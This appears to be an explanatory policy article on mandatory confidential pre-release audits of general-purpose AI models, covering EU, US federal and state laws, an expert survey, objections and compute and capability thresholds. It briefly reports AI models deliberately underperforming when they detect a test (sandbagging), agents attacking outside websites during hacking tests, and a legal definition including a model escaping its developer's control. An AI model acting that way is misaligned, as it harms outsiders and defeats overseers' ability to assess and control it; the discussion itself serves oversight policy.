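# Mandatory Confidential Audits of General-Purpose AI Models Before Release

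## What a confidential audit before release is, and how close current law comes

A mandatory confidential audit of a general-purpose AI model is an independent examination that the law requires before a company releases the model, under rules that keep the model's details secret. The examiner sees material that the public never sees and reports to a government body that can act on the findings. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, compares such examiners to the accounting firms that sign off on a public company's books. Both come from outside the company and have access to private records, but accountants review a year that has ended, while an audit before release takes place before the public has used the product.

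No law in the United States or the European Union yet requires a confidential audit of general-purpose AI models before release. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, but they are yearly rather than tied to a release. The EU requires work before release but leaves most of it to the company. The US federal government offers testing before release, but companies may decline it.

### Models, weights and training compute

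A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering chemistry questions, and other companies can build it into their own products. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the term "foundation model" for much the same thing, and adds the word "frontier" for the models that took the most computing power to train.

A general-purpose AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds the program a stretch of text and has it predict what comes next. Software then measures how far off the prediction was and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. Later rounds of training push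 the model towards following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Nobody programs the resulting abilities directly, so even the developer has to test a finished model to learn what it can do. The weights are also the most valuable part to steal, because whoever copies them has the model and can try to train the refusals away.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this process takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model that uses all its weights on every fragment, engineers estimate it as

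C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments, or tokens, that the model processes in training. The six comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and about four to work out the corrections. A model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That falls just short of the 10²⁶ at which the Illinois law begins to apply, although the Illinois count also includes any later fine-tuning. Lawmakers find the measure convenient because a developer knows the figure before anyone has run a single test. It records what went into the model, and it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

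The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that comes specifically from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread through the many products built on them. American texts use the narrower term "catastrophic risk" and put numbers on it. The Illinois statute defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that slowly erodes privacy across a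 continent could therefore meet the European definition but would not meet the Illinois one.

### Testing, compliance and adequacy

People use the word "audit" for work of very different depth. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework (its written rules for handling severe risks) that staff will test how well each new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer also promises to add filters that block such requests if the model scores above a set level.

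An outsider could do an evaluation, which means testing the model directly by asking it the virus questions, attacking the filters and recording the results. An outsider could instead check compliance, by reading the company's test logs and approvals and interviewing its staff to find out whether they ran the promised tests and switched on the promised filters. Or the outsider could judge whether the framework is adequate, which means asking whether the virus test would catch a dangerous model, whether the level for adding filters is too high, and whether the filters would hold against a patient attacker.

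A company's compliance with its own framework does not show whether its model is safe. A company with a weak framework can follow it exactly and pass a compliance check every year. A company may also skip its own procedures and release a model that happens to be harmless.

Compliance is the easiest of these to write into law, because an auditor can check the company against its own document. Judging adequacy requires an outside standard, and the field has only a weak basis for setting one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes assessment as an open technical and policy problem, because evaluations often fail to measure what their makers intend and experts agree little about which risks matter most or how they would arise.

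### From notification to a decision on release

The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", trains and releases the model. The auditor may be a private organisation or a public institute, but must be independent of the developer. The regulator is the public authority that receives the findings and has legal powers over the developer.

A complete audit would run roughly like this. Some weeks before the planned release, the developer notifies the regulator that it has a new model of a kind the law covers. It hires an approved auditor and gives the auditor its safety framework, its own test results and access to a near-final version of the model, perhaps in a room on the developer's premises where the auditor may not copy anything. The auditor repeats the most important tests, adds some of its own, tries to break the safeguards and checks the developer's records against its promises. The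 developer sees the findings, fixes what it can and disputes what it thinks is wrong. The auditor then sends a full report to the regulator, and the public gets a version with the sensitive parts removed. After reading the report, the regulator allows the release, attaches conditions to it, or holds the model back until the developer has dealt with the problem.

### The law in December 2026

As of 8 December 2026, the main instruments stand as follows.

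| Instrument | Legal status | Mandatory? | Before release? | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Act in force; duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026. Signing the Code is voluntary | Risk assessment: yes. Independent audit: not under the Act itself | Yes | AI Office gets the full framework; the public gets summaries at most |
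| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | In effect; directs federal agencies, not developers | No | Yes, for up to 30 days | Confidentiality, security and intellectual-property terms; classified benchmarks |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill; referred to House committees on 23 July 2026 | Would be | No; yearly audits, plus assessments at least every six months | Auditors see unredacted material; the public sees redacted reports |
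| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publication and reporting: yes. Audit: no | A public report is due by release; no outside examination | Developer may redact what it publishes |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publication and reporting: yes. Audit: no | A public report is due by release; no outside examination | Developer may redact, with reasons and records |
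| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 7 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, for large developers | No; yearly audits | Auditor sees unredacted material under the developer's security rules; state and public get a redacted report |
| California Assure Act (AB 1) | Bill; introduced 7 December 2026 | Would be | Would cover development as well as release | Would extend SB 53, which allows redactions |
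| China's filing of generative AI services | Interim measures in force since August 2023 | Yes, for public services able to influence opinion | Yes, before launch | Officials and reviewers must protect trade secrets |

The EU rules come close to the full model on timing. A developer that signs the Code of Practice must finish a full risk assessment before it puts a model with systemic risk on the market, may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and must send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission body in charge, before release. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes these duties and notes that companies may skip the Code and show compliance with the Act in some other way. The developer, rather than an independent body, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office does not have to approve anything before release.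 The Code's appendix on evaluation asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators but excuses them in some cases, such as when they search and find nobody qualified. The Commission can demand information, get access to a model or order a recall, but those powers tend to matter only once a model is on the market.

The American executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, takes almost the opposite approach. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. The order therefore provides for outside testing, early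 access and secrecy, but it doesn't require developers to take part or give the government a way to hold a model back. Its benchmarks cover cyber capabilities but not biological weapons or loss of control. Its terms also expressly may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The administration may be stricter in practice than the text of the order. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that it "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." This is one group's account and needs corroboration. If the account is right, the government is relying on some power or pressure other than this order.

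The state laws grew out of a different idea. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and has public bodies check their claims. California's SB 53, which Center Forward (2026) counts among the country's most significant AI regulations, requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. But the law firm Akerman finds no clear mechanism in California or New York for verifying that a developer follows its own framework, and Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on standards and a state registry for AI auditors, as StateScoop reported in *Newsom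 signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). These laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire them.

New York's RAISE Act is closely modeled on California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). All frontier developers must publish a transparency report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish and follow a safety framework, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The original bill would have let the attorney general read each developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Neither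 state's law requires an outsider to examine a model before or after release.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party for an audit every year. California and New York have no such requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot tie payment to the result. The developer must provide access to all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

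The Illinois audit is limited in scope. The statute lists ten topics that a safety framework must address, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the security of unreleased weights, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* calls this "relatively modest", since nobody has to evaluate the model's capabilities or decide whether its safeguards are good enough. The audits are also not tied to releases, so a developer could receive its audit report in March, release a far more capable model in April, and have no further obligation to an auditor until the following year. The law's only true precondition is that, from January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. That statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses and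 owners, and does not require anyone to examine the model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would require a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one. Unlike Illinois, it would also make the very largest developers retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor with a government licence, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. King, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this design because it keeps technical detail, which would soon become outdated, out of the statute. However, an IVO would have to put a value on "anticipated benefits", and two honest auditors could differ enormously on that.

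Under the bill, a developer can release a model without waiting for an audit. The IVO must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new capabilities overturn its earlier finding, but models can launch between reports. Zweifel-Keegan observed in *A view from DC* that the June draft preceding the bill was not a system of pre-market review and gave no agency a veto over releases. The introduced text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but this emergency power does not include routine approval of releases.

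California's newest proposal, the Assure Act, might close some of the gap in timing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026, and her office's page, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), lists Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors. The bill would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Auditors inside the company would see a model long before the public does, but that alone would not oblige the company to wait for their verdict before releasing it. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator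 who strongly endorses the bill in *RTFB*, expects its technical problems to be fixed, so the text will probably change.

China requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion. But the duty applies to the service rather than the model, and the assessment focuses on content that the state forbids. Companies may also do the assessment themselves, so the scheme does not require an independent auditor.

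Much of the US law could change within months. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The Illinois statute lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A broader draft from the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would pre-empt state laws on model development for three years, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft could conflict with the new California proposals. Neither has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entry shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the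 day it was introduced. It will lapse and have to be reintroduced unless both chambers pass it before the next Congress opens on 3 January 2027.

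## Deciding whether to require audits

The case for compulsory audits starts from incentives. A developer knows more about its model than anyone outside the company. It earns money by releasing the model early, while other people would bear much of the harm if the model proved dangerous. A developer that dislikes the terms of a voluntary review can refuse or narrow it. Supporters conclude that the law should make developers open their models to someone they do not control. This is a good argument for some kind of outside scrutiny, but it does not show whether an audit would find the danger.

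### The argument for a mandate

The gap in knowledge comes partly from what developers hold back and partly from which tests they choose to run. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a position statement for the European think tank interface, points out that whoever tests a general-purpose model has great discretion over the method and can bias the result. It compares internal testing to writing and grading your own exam. Developers also miss abilities they didn't think to test for, which an outsider with different tests may find.

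Publication could close some of this gap without an auditor, but developers can't safely publish everything, and readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, has proposed rules under which an independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and state publicly whether the redactions were appropriate.

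AI companies plausibly have an incentive to release models early. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and investors like new products. Soder and Oueslati cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where profit undermined internal checks. These cases support the point about incentives but complicate their argument, because Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors who approved the accounts for years. They show that an auditor whom the company picks and pays can miss the problem or ignore it.

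Developers have reasons to be careful, since a disaster would wreck their business. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company will slow or stop work when the safety risk is unacceptable. That promise still leaves OpenAI to decide which risks are acceptable.

A developer can profit from releasing a model early even when the expected damage exceeds its earnings, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion would earn $200 million by releasing a model a month early, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, so the early release looks profitable. These numbers are invented, and they leave out what users gain from having the model sooner. The company's expected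 loss falls short of the expected damage only when the damage exceeds what it could pay, or when victims cannot trace the harm back to it. For smaller harms, the threat of lawsuits may be enough. The reasoning therefore supports a mandate aimed at catastrophic risk better than one covering every fault a model might have.

Testing of AI agents has already harmed outsiders. In 2026, agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). The damage was far smaller than the catastrophes that the state laws define, but it fell on organisations that had no say in the tests. Because the attacks happened before release, an audit tied only to the release date would have come too late to prevent them.

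The claim about voluntary review is harder to judge. Much of this review already takes place, so an opponent of mandatory audits can fairly ask what a legal duty would add. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that developers work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on evaluations before release, and that US companies have partnered with Britain's AI Security Institute. After the hacking incidents, the heads of leading companies also committed to evaluation by independent auditors.

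Requiring audits would cover companies that refuse voluntary ones. It might also make evaluators more candid. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who backed California's two new auditor laws, told CalMatters that evaluators choose their words carefully because they want the companies to "let us back in." Her account is second-hand and she has a position to defend, but such pressure is likely when a company can end the relationship at will. A mandate would relieve that pressure only if the law also specified what the auditor gets to see. A developer that can choose its auditor and set the terms can narrow a compulsory review almost as easily as a voluntary one.

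### What experts expect, and what they were asked

Most of the evidence so far on whether audits would reduce the risk is opinion. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts on 27 safety measures, which were drawn from the literature and refined at a workshop. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 completed the survey. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would reduce risk in four areas taken from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

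The survey described a third-party audit as an outside assessment before release that judges the model's safety or informs such a judgement. The auditor could be a government or an independent body, and would have enough technical access to retrain the model for testing, or equivalent access. Such an audit would examine the model much more deeply than the compliance check in the Illinois law. Between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the risk area, agreed that third-party audits would reduce risk, and almost two-thirds put them in their top ten.

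| Measure | Agreed it would reduce risk (range across the four areas) | Did not reject it as infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | 98% |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | 99% |
| Outside review of the developer's testing procedure | 63–83% | 97% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 99% |
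| Limits on intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% | 97% |

The 98% feasibility figure is of very little use to a lawmaker, because it counts every respondent who did not mark the measure "not feasible". All 27 measures scored at least 91%, including techniques for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, which several respondents called too immature to rely on. Only 24 of the 76 respondents commented on feasibility.

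The agreement figures are more informative, but they depend on assumptions that opponents of a mandate doubt. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. They acknowledge that this may have made the results too optimistic, and they warn against reading agreement as support for adopting a measure, since the survey did not weigh costs.

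The sample also underrepresents people from industry, who made up 17.2% of the invitation list but 7.9% of respondents. The researchers chose whom to invite, and a quarter of those invited finished. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on a figure like 62%.

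In the survey, risk assessments before release, which a developer can carry out itself, scored about as well as audits by outsiders, so the ratings don't clearly show that an outsider adds anything. The written comments do support using an outsider, because several respondents worried that a company assessing its own model would be biased towards releasing it. The survey is good evidence that specialists from several fields think audits belong on the shortlist, but it can't show how much risk an audit would remove.

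Later evidence has mostly been opinion. A CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favour of standards for independent evaluators, and that nearly 30 countries supported a statement calling for independent evaluations. About three in four Californians surveyed by the Carnegie Endowment said the government should require testing of advanced models. Uuk and colleagues had instead asked for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes. Such data may never exist for catastrophes, because nobody could detect a fall in risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 by counting disasters. A more practical measure would be how often outside examiners find a serious problem that the developer missed, and whether the developer then fixes it.

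### Objections to a mandate

California's SB 53 originally required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

Companies' most concrete objection is delay. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a provision, not yet law, that would require leading developers to undergo an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. OpenAI replied that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against those same risks (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Such a delay would matter, because attackers would not wait for the reviews to finish. But the state could not use the findings to halt development, so any delay would come from the staff time a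 review takes or from a company's reluctance to launch with a bad review pending. The objection is much stronger against a law that requires an audit to be finished before every release.

Soder and Oueslati argue that audits would help Europe's competitiveness rather than hurt it. They say that Europe will gain more from using AI in its industries than from building the largest models, and that small firms that build on those models have to accept whatever terms the big developers offer. Independent audit findings would let these firms know what they are buying. This is plausible, though Soder and Oueslati offer no data for it, and it works only if the firms can read some of the findings.

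Soder and Oueslati call the cost of an audit minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training, but they give no figure. Most proposals also exempt small companies. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. The Massachusetts provision applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026).

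Some critics suspect that large developers welcome the expense of audits because they can afford it and future rivals can't. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of using its proposals to lock in its dominance. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. High thresholds partly address this concern, although a growing competitor will eventually cross them.

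The most serious difficulty is that the tests are immature, and even supporters concede much of this. Anthropic writes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", but still wants developers to engage an evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that the third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposals for a federal law depend on prerequisites that OpenAI does not state. Soder and Oueslati argue, however, that evaluators will not enter the market until the law creates demand. They would require assessments by default and excuse a developer only if it searched for four weeks and found no qualified evaluator.

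The decision depends heavily on whether the law requires developers only to have their models audited or also to pass the audit. Lawmakers can require an audit while the tests are still poor, because an honest auditor can report that the evidence is inconclusive. Requiring models to pass is harder to justify until people trust the tests.

Poor tests can also give false reassurance. Several of Uuk's respondents warned that audits alone may not deal with complex or long-term risks. Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI because restricting its deployment will not prevent a catastrophe. If that is right, a clean audit at release could make an already dangerous development process look safe. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring auditors to list what they could not test, and by refusing to treat a good report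 as a legal defence.

Every auditor with deep access is another target for thieves, especially if it holds a version of the model with the safeguards removed. Anthropic would forbid evaluators to copy or keep confidential material and would require their security to match their level of access. A poorly protected auditor could still do more harm than its audit prevents, so a government that cannot secure deep access should not yet require it.

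State rules could also conflict. OpenAI (2025) told California's governor that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without making anyone safer. Developers would waste effort if several states demanded different tests on different dates, but states could avoid most of that by accepting one another's reports. Many state politicians distrust the proposed federal solution, which is to pre-empt state AI laws. Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* describes a bipartisan letter asking Congress to reject the pre-emption in the draft Great American AI Act. Anthropic would accept pre-emption only in exchange for a federal regime at least as strict as its own proposal.

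### Alternatives to audits

Having companies publish their safety frameworks is the cheapest alternative to audits, and California already requires it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A published framework gives outsiders a promise to hold the company to, but they have to trust the company's account of most of what happens inside. An audit law needs such a document anyway, so a state that starts with transparency loses little by adding audits later.

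Voluntary government testing goes deeper. A public institute does not depend on developers' fees, and it can use classified information that a private auditor may never see. But developers can decline to be tested. Congress could make government testing mandatory, which is roughly what OpenAI proposed in June 2026, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Under that proposal, the most capable models would have to undergo federal evaluations before release, but regulators could not decide whether a model may be released. Anthropic thinks government evaluators could eventually replace private ones if the government builds the capacity.

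An agreement among the developers would be quicker than a statute, but it would bind only the companies that sign. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and legislators from New York and Illinois have asked the companies to negotiate a shared framework for pacing development, with third parties verifying that they follow it. The legislators say this would not replace government action.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, which gives it a reason to take care beforehand without requiring officials to choose the tests. Liability works worst for the harms that motivate a mandate, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its worth. Victims would also have to prove that the model contributed to the harm, often with evidence that only the developer holds. Audit reports could supply some of that evidence, so audits and liability work better together, as long as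 passing an audit does not protect the developer from claims. Anthropic's proposal rules out such protection.

Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available to victims, and insurers would have a reason to charge careless developers more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. An insurer would probably want the model inspected before writing a policy, and that inspection would be an audit with the insurer as the client.

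### Who supports a mandate

interface made its case in March 2025, while the EU's Code of Practice was still in draft. Soder and Oueslati argued that EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes, boilers and the largest online platforms. Boilers are a weak comparison, because engineers agree on how to test them. Online platforms are a better one, since the EU imposed yearly audits on them while that field was also young. The final Code allows more exceptions than interface wanted.

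Anthropic first advocated third-party testing and now wants it to be mandatory. *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argued that the industry needed an effective testing regime. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough, citing the effect of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model on cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified third parties to test models in four risk areas, much as aircraft are inspected, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model. The company's detailed proposal is more tentative about that power, and one of its options would let the agency act only through the courts.

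Anthropic and safety groups support the Massachusetts provision, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI would rather have states copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like a yearly car inspection, whereas the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. His comparison also suggests why supporters want the stricter version, since a routine inspection would not reveal dangers inside the engine.

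On 9 September Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. This need not be a reversal, because the provision contains both a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois and the evaluations every 120 days, and the company can favour the audit while opposing the evaluations. The provision's future is uncertain. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House version of the bill omits it and that the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

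Less than a week after that post, Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported the requirement for independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for third-party assessment. The bill's six-monthly reviews of safeguards are close to what OpenAI resisted in Massachusetts. Lehane offered an explanation in his post, writing that OpenAI prefers federal rules because Congress can set one standard for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. OpenAI and Anthropic now both accept compulsory outside assessment at the federal level, but their June proposals differed on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

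## Deciding which models must be audited

A law that requires audits has to define which models need one. If the definition is too broad, the few qualified auditors will spend their time on harmless models, but if it is too narrow, a dangerous model can reach the public before any outsider has looked at it. Because the audit happens before release, the developer also has to know that the law covers a model while there is still time to examine it.

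Lawmakers can sort models by the computing power used to train them, by what they can do in tests, by the size of their developer, or by how many people use them and for what. The choice can remain undecided even after a law has passed. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing SB 53.

### Training compute

A compute threshold is the easiest line to apply in advance, because developers plan a large training run beforehand and can estimate its total from the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. Many large models use only some of their weights on each token, and for those models N is the number of "active" parameters, the weights that do the work on a given token. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens takes

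6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Suppose a developer uses 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's original training run. That is nearly ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but 4% short of 10²⁶, the threshold in both the Illinois law and the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. If the developer then uses another 10% on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers, the total reaches 1.056 × 10²⁶. This puts the model over the bill's threshold because the U.S. House of Representatives text counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. A law that counted only the original run would let developers stay below the threshold by moving work to later stages.

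A developer could also train a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens to imitate the large one. This technique, called distillation, can pass on much of the large model's ability. Training the small model takes only 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | Operations | Over the EU's 10²⁵? | Over the US 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, original run | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
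| Large model after reinforcement learning | 1.056 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Small distilled model | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The small model is less certain to stay under Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations than the table suggests. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They exclude the compute used to train the large "parent" model but count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the large model would use about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The small model is 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations below the threshold, which is enough for the large model to generate roughly 5.8 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the small model's training text.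 If the large model had generated all 30 trillion, the small model's total would be about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times the threshold.

A developer could avoid counting the compute used to generate synthetic text by publishing the text, because the guidelines exclude public data. More simply, the developer of the large model could stay under a compute threshold by slightly shortening the original training run and skipping some of the reinforcement learning. It could also estimate its compute on the low side, since the guidelines accept any method that is accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. A developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10²⁵.

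More fundamentally, compute measures the effort that went into a model rather than how dangerous the model is. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. It also notes that developers increasingly build models on one another's outputs, which makes it harder to tell whose compute produced an ability. A compute threshold will cover almost any model that is the largest of its time, but also large models that turn out to be unremarkable.

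A regulator can check the training compute figure fairly easily without inspecting the model. It can ask for the parameter and token counts, apply the formula, and compare the result with an estimate from the hardware, which is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In the guidelines' example, a chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and training is assumed to achieve half of that. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need about 49 days to train the large model. If the developer's rental invoices and electricity bills showed 100 days, the developer would have to explain the difference.

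The EU's AI Office began using its power to ask such questions on 24 August 2026, when it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Measured capability

A capability threshold is more closely tied to the harms the law is meant to prevent than a compute threshold is. If a small distilled model can break into a bank's computers, a test of hacking ability will show it, however little compute was used in training. Under the same test, a huge model that hacks badly would be exempt.

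The US executive order of 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The order is in effect, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, but developers can decline to take part.

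Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass or fail it, but it also prevents them from working out for themselves whether a model qualifies. The order therefore lets developers consult the government during development and lets agencies share results with them where appropriate. That may be enough for a voluntary programme. Under a mandatory law, a company facing penalties would want to know the threshold and how to contest the result, so the regulator would probably have to publish at least the kind of task and the qualifying level. Because the order's test covers only hacking, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

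Using capability to decide which models must be audited is difficult in practice because someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A short screening test can solve this if it is cheap enough to run on every large model, but developers will usually run it themselves. A developer that wants to avoid an audit can report a low score after giving the model few attempts, poor instructions and no tools. Models may also deliberately underperform when they detect a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A screening score is therefore trustworthy only if an outsider can repeat the test on the same version of the model.

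Few public bodies could repeat these tests for every developer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff on 2 August 2026, when the EU gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models. A unit that size could rerun screening tests on a sample of models, but it would struggle to examine each new version of every model in depth.

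### The developer's size

The FRONTIER Act uses both a compute threshold and the developer's finances. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It is a "large" one if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These totals would be checked on the first day of each month. Both large and very large developers would need the yearly compliance audit, but only very large developers would need a licensed organisation to judge their safeguards.

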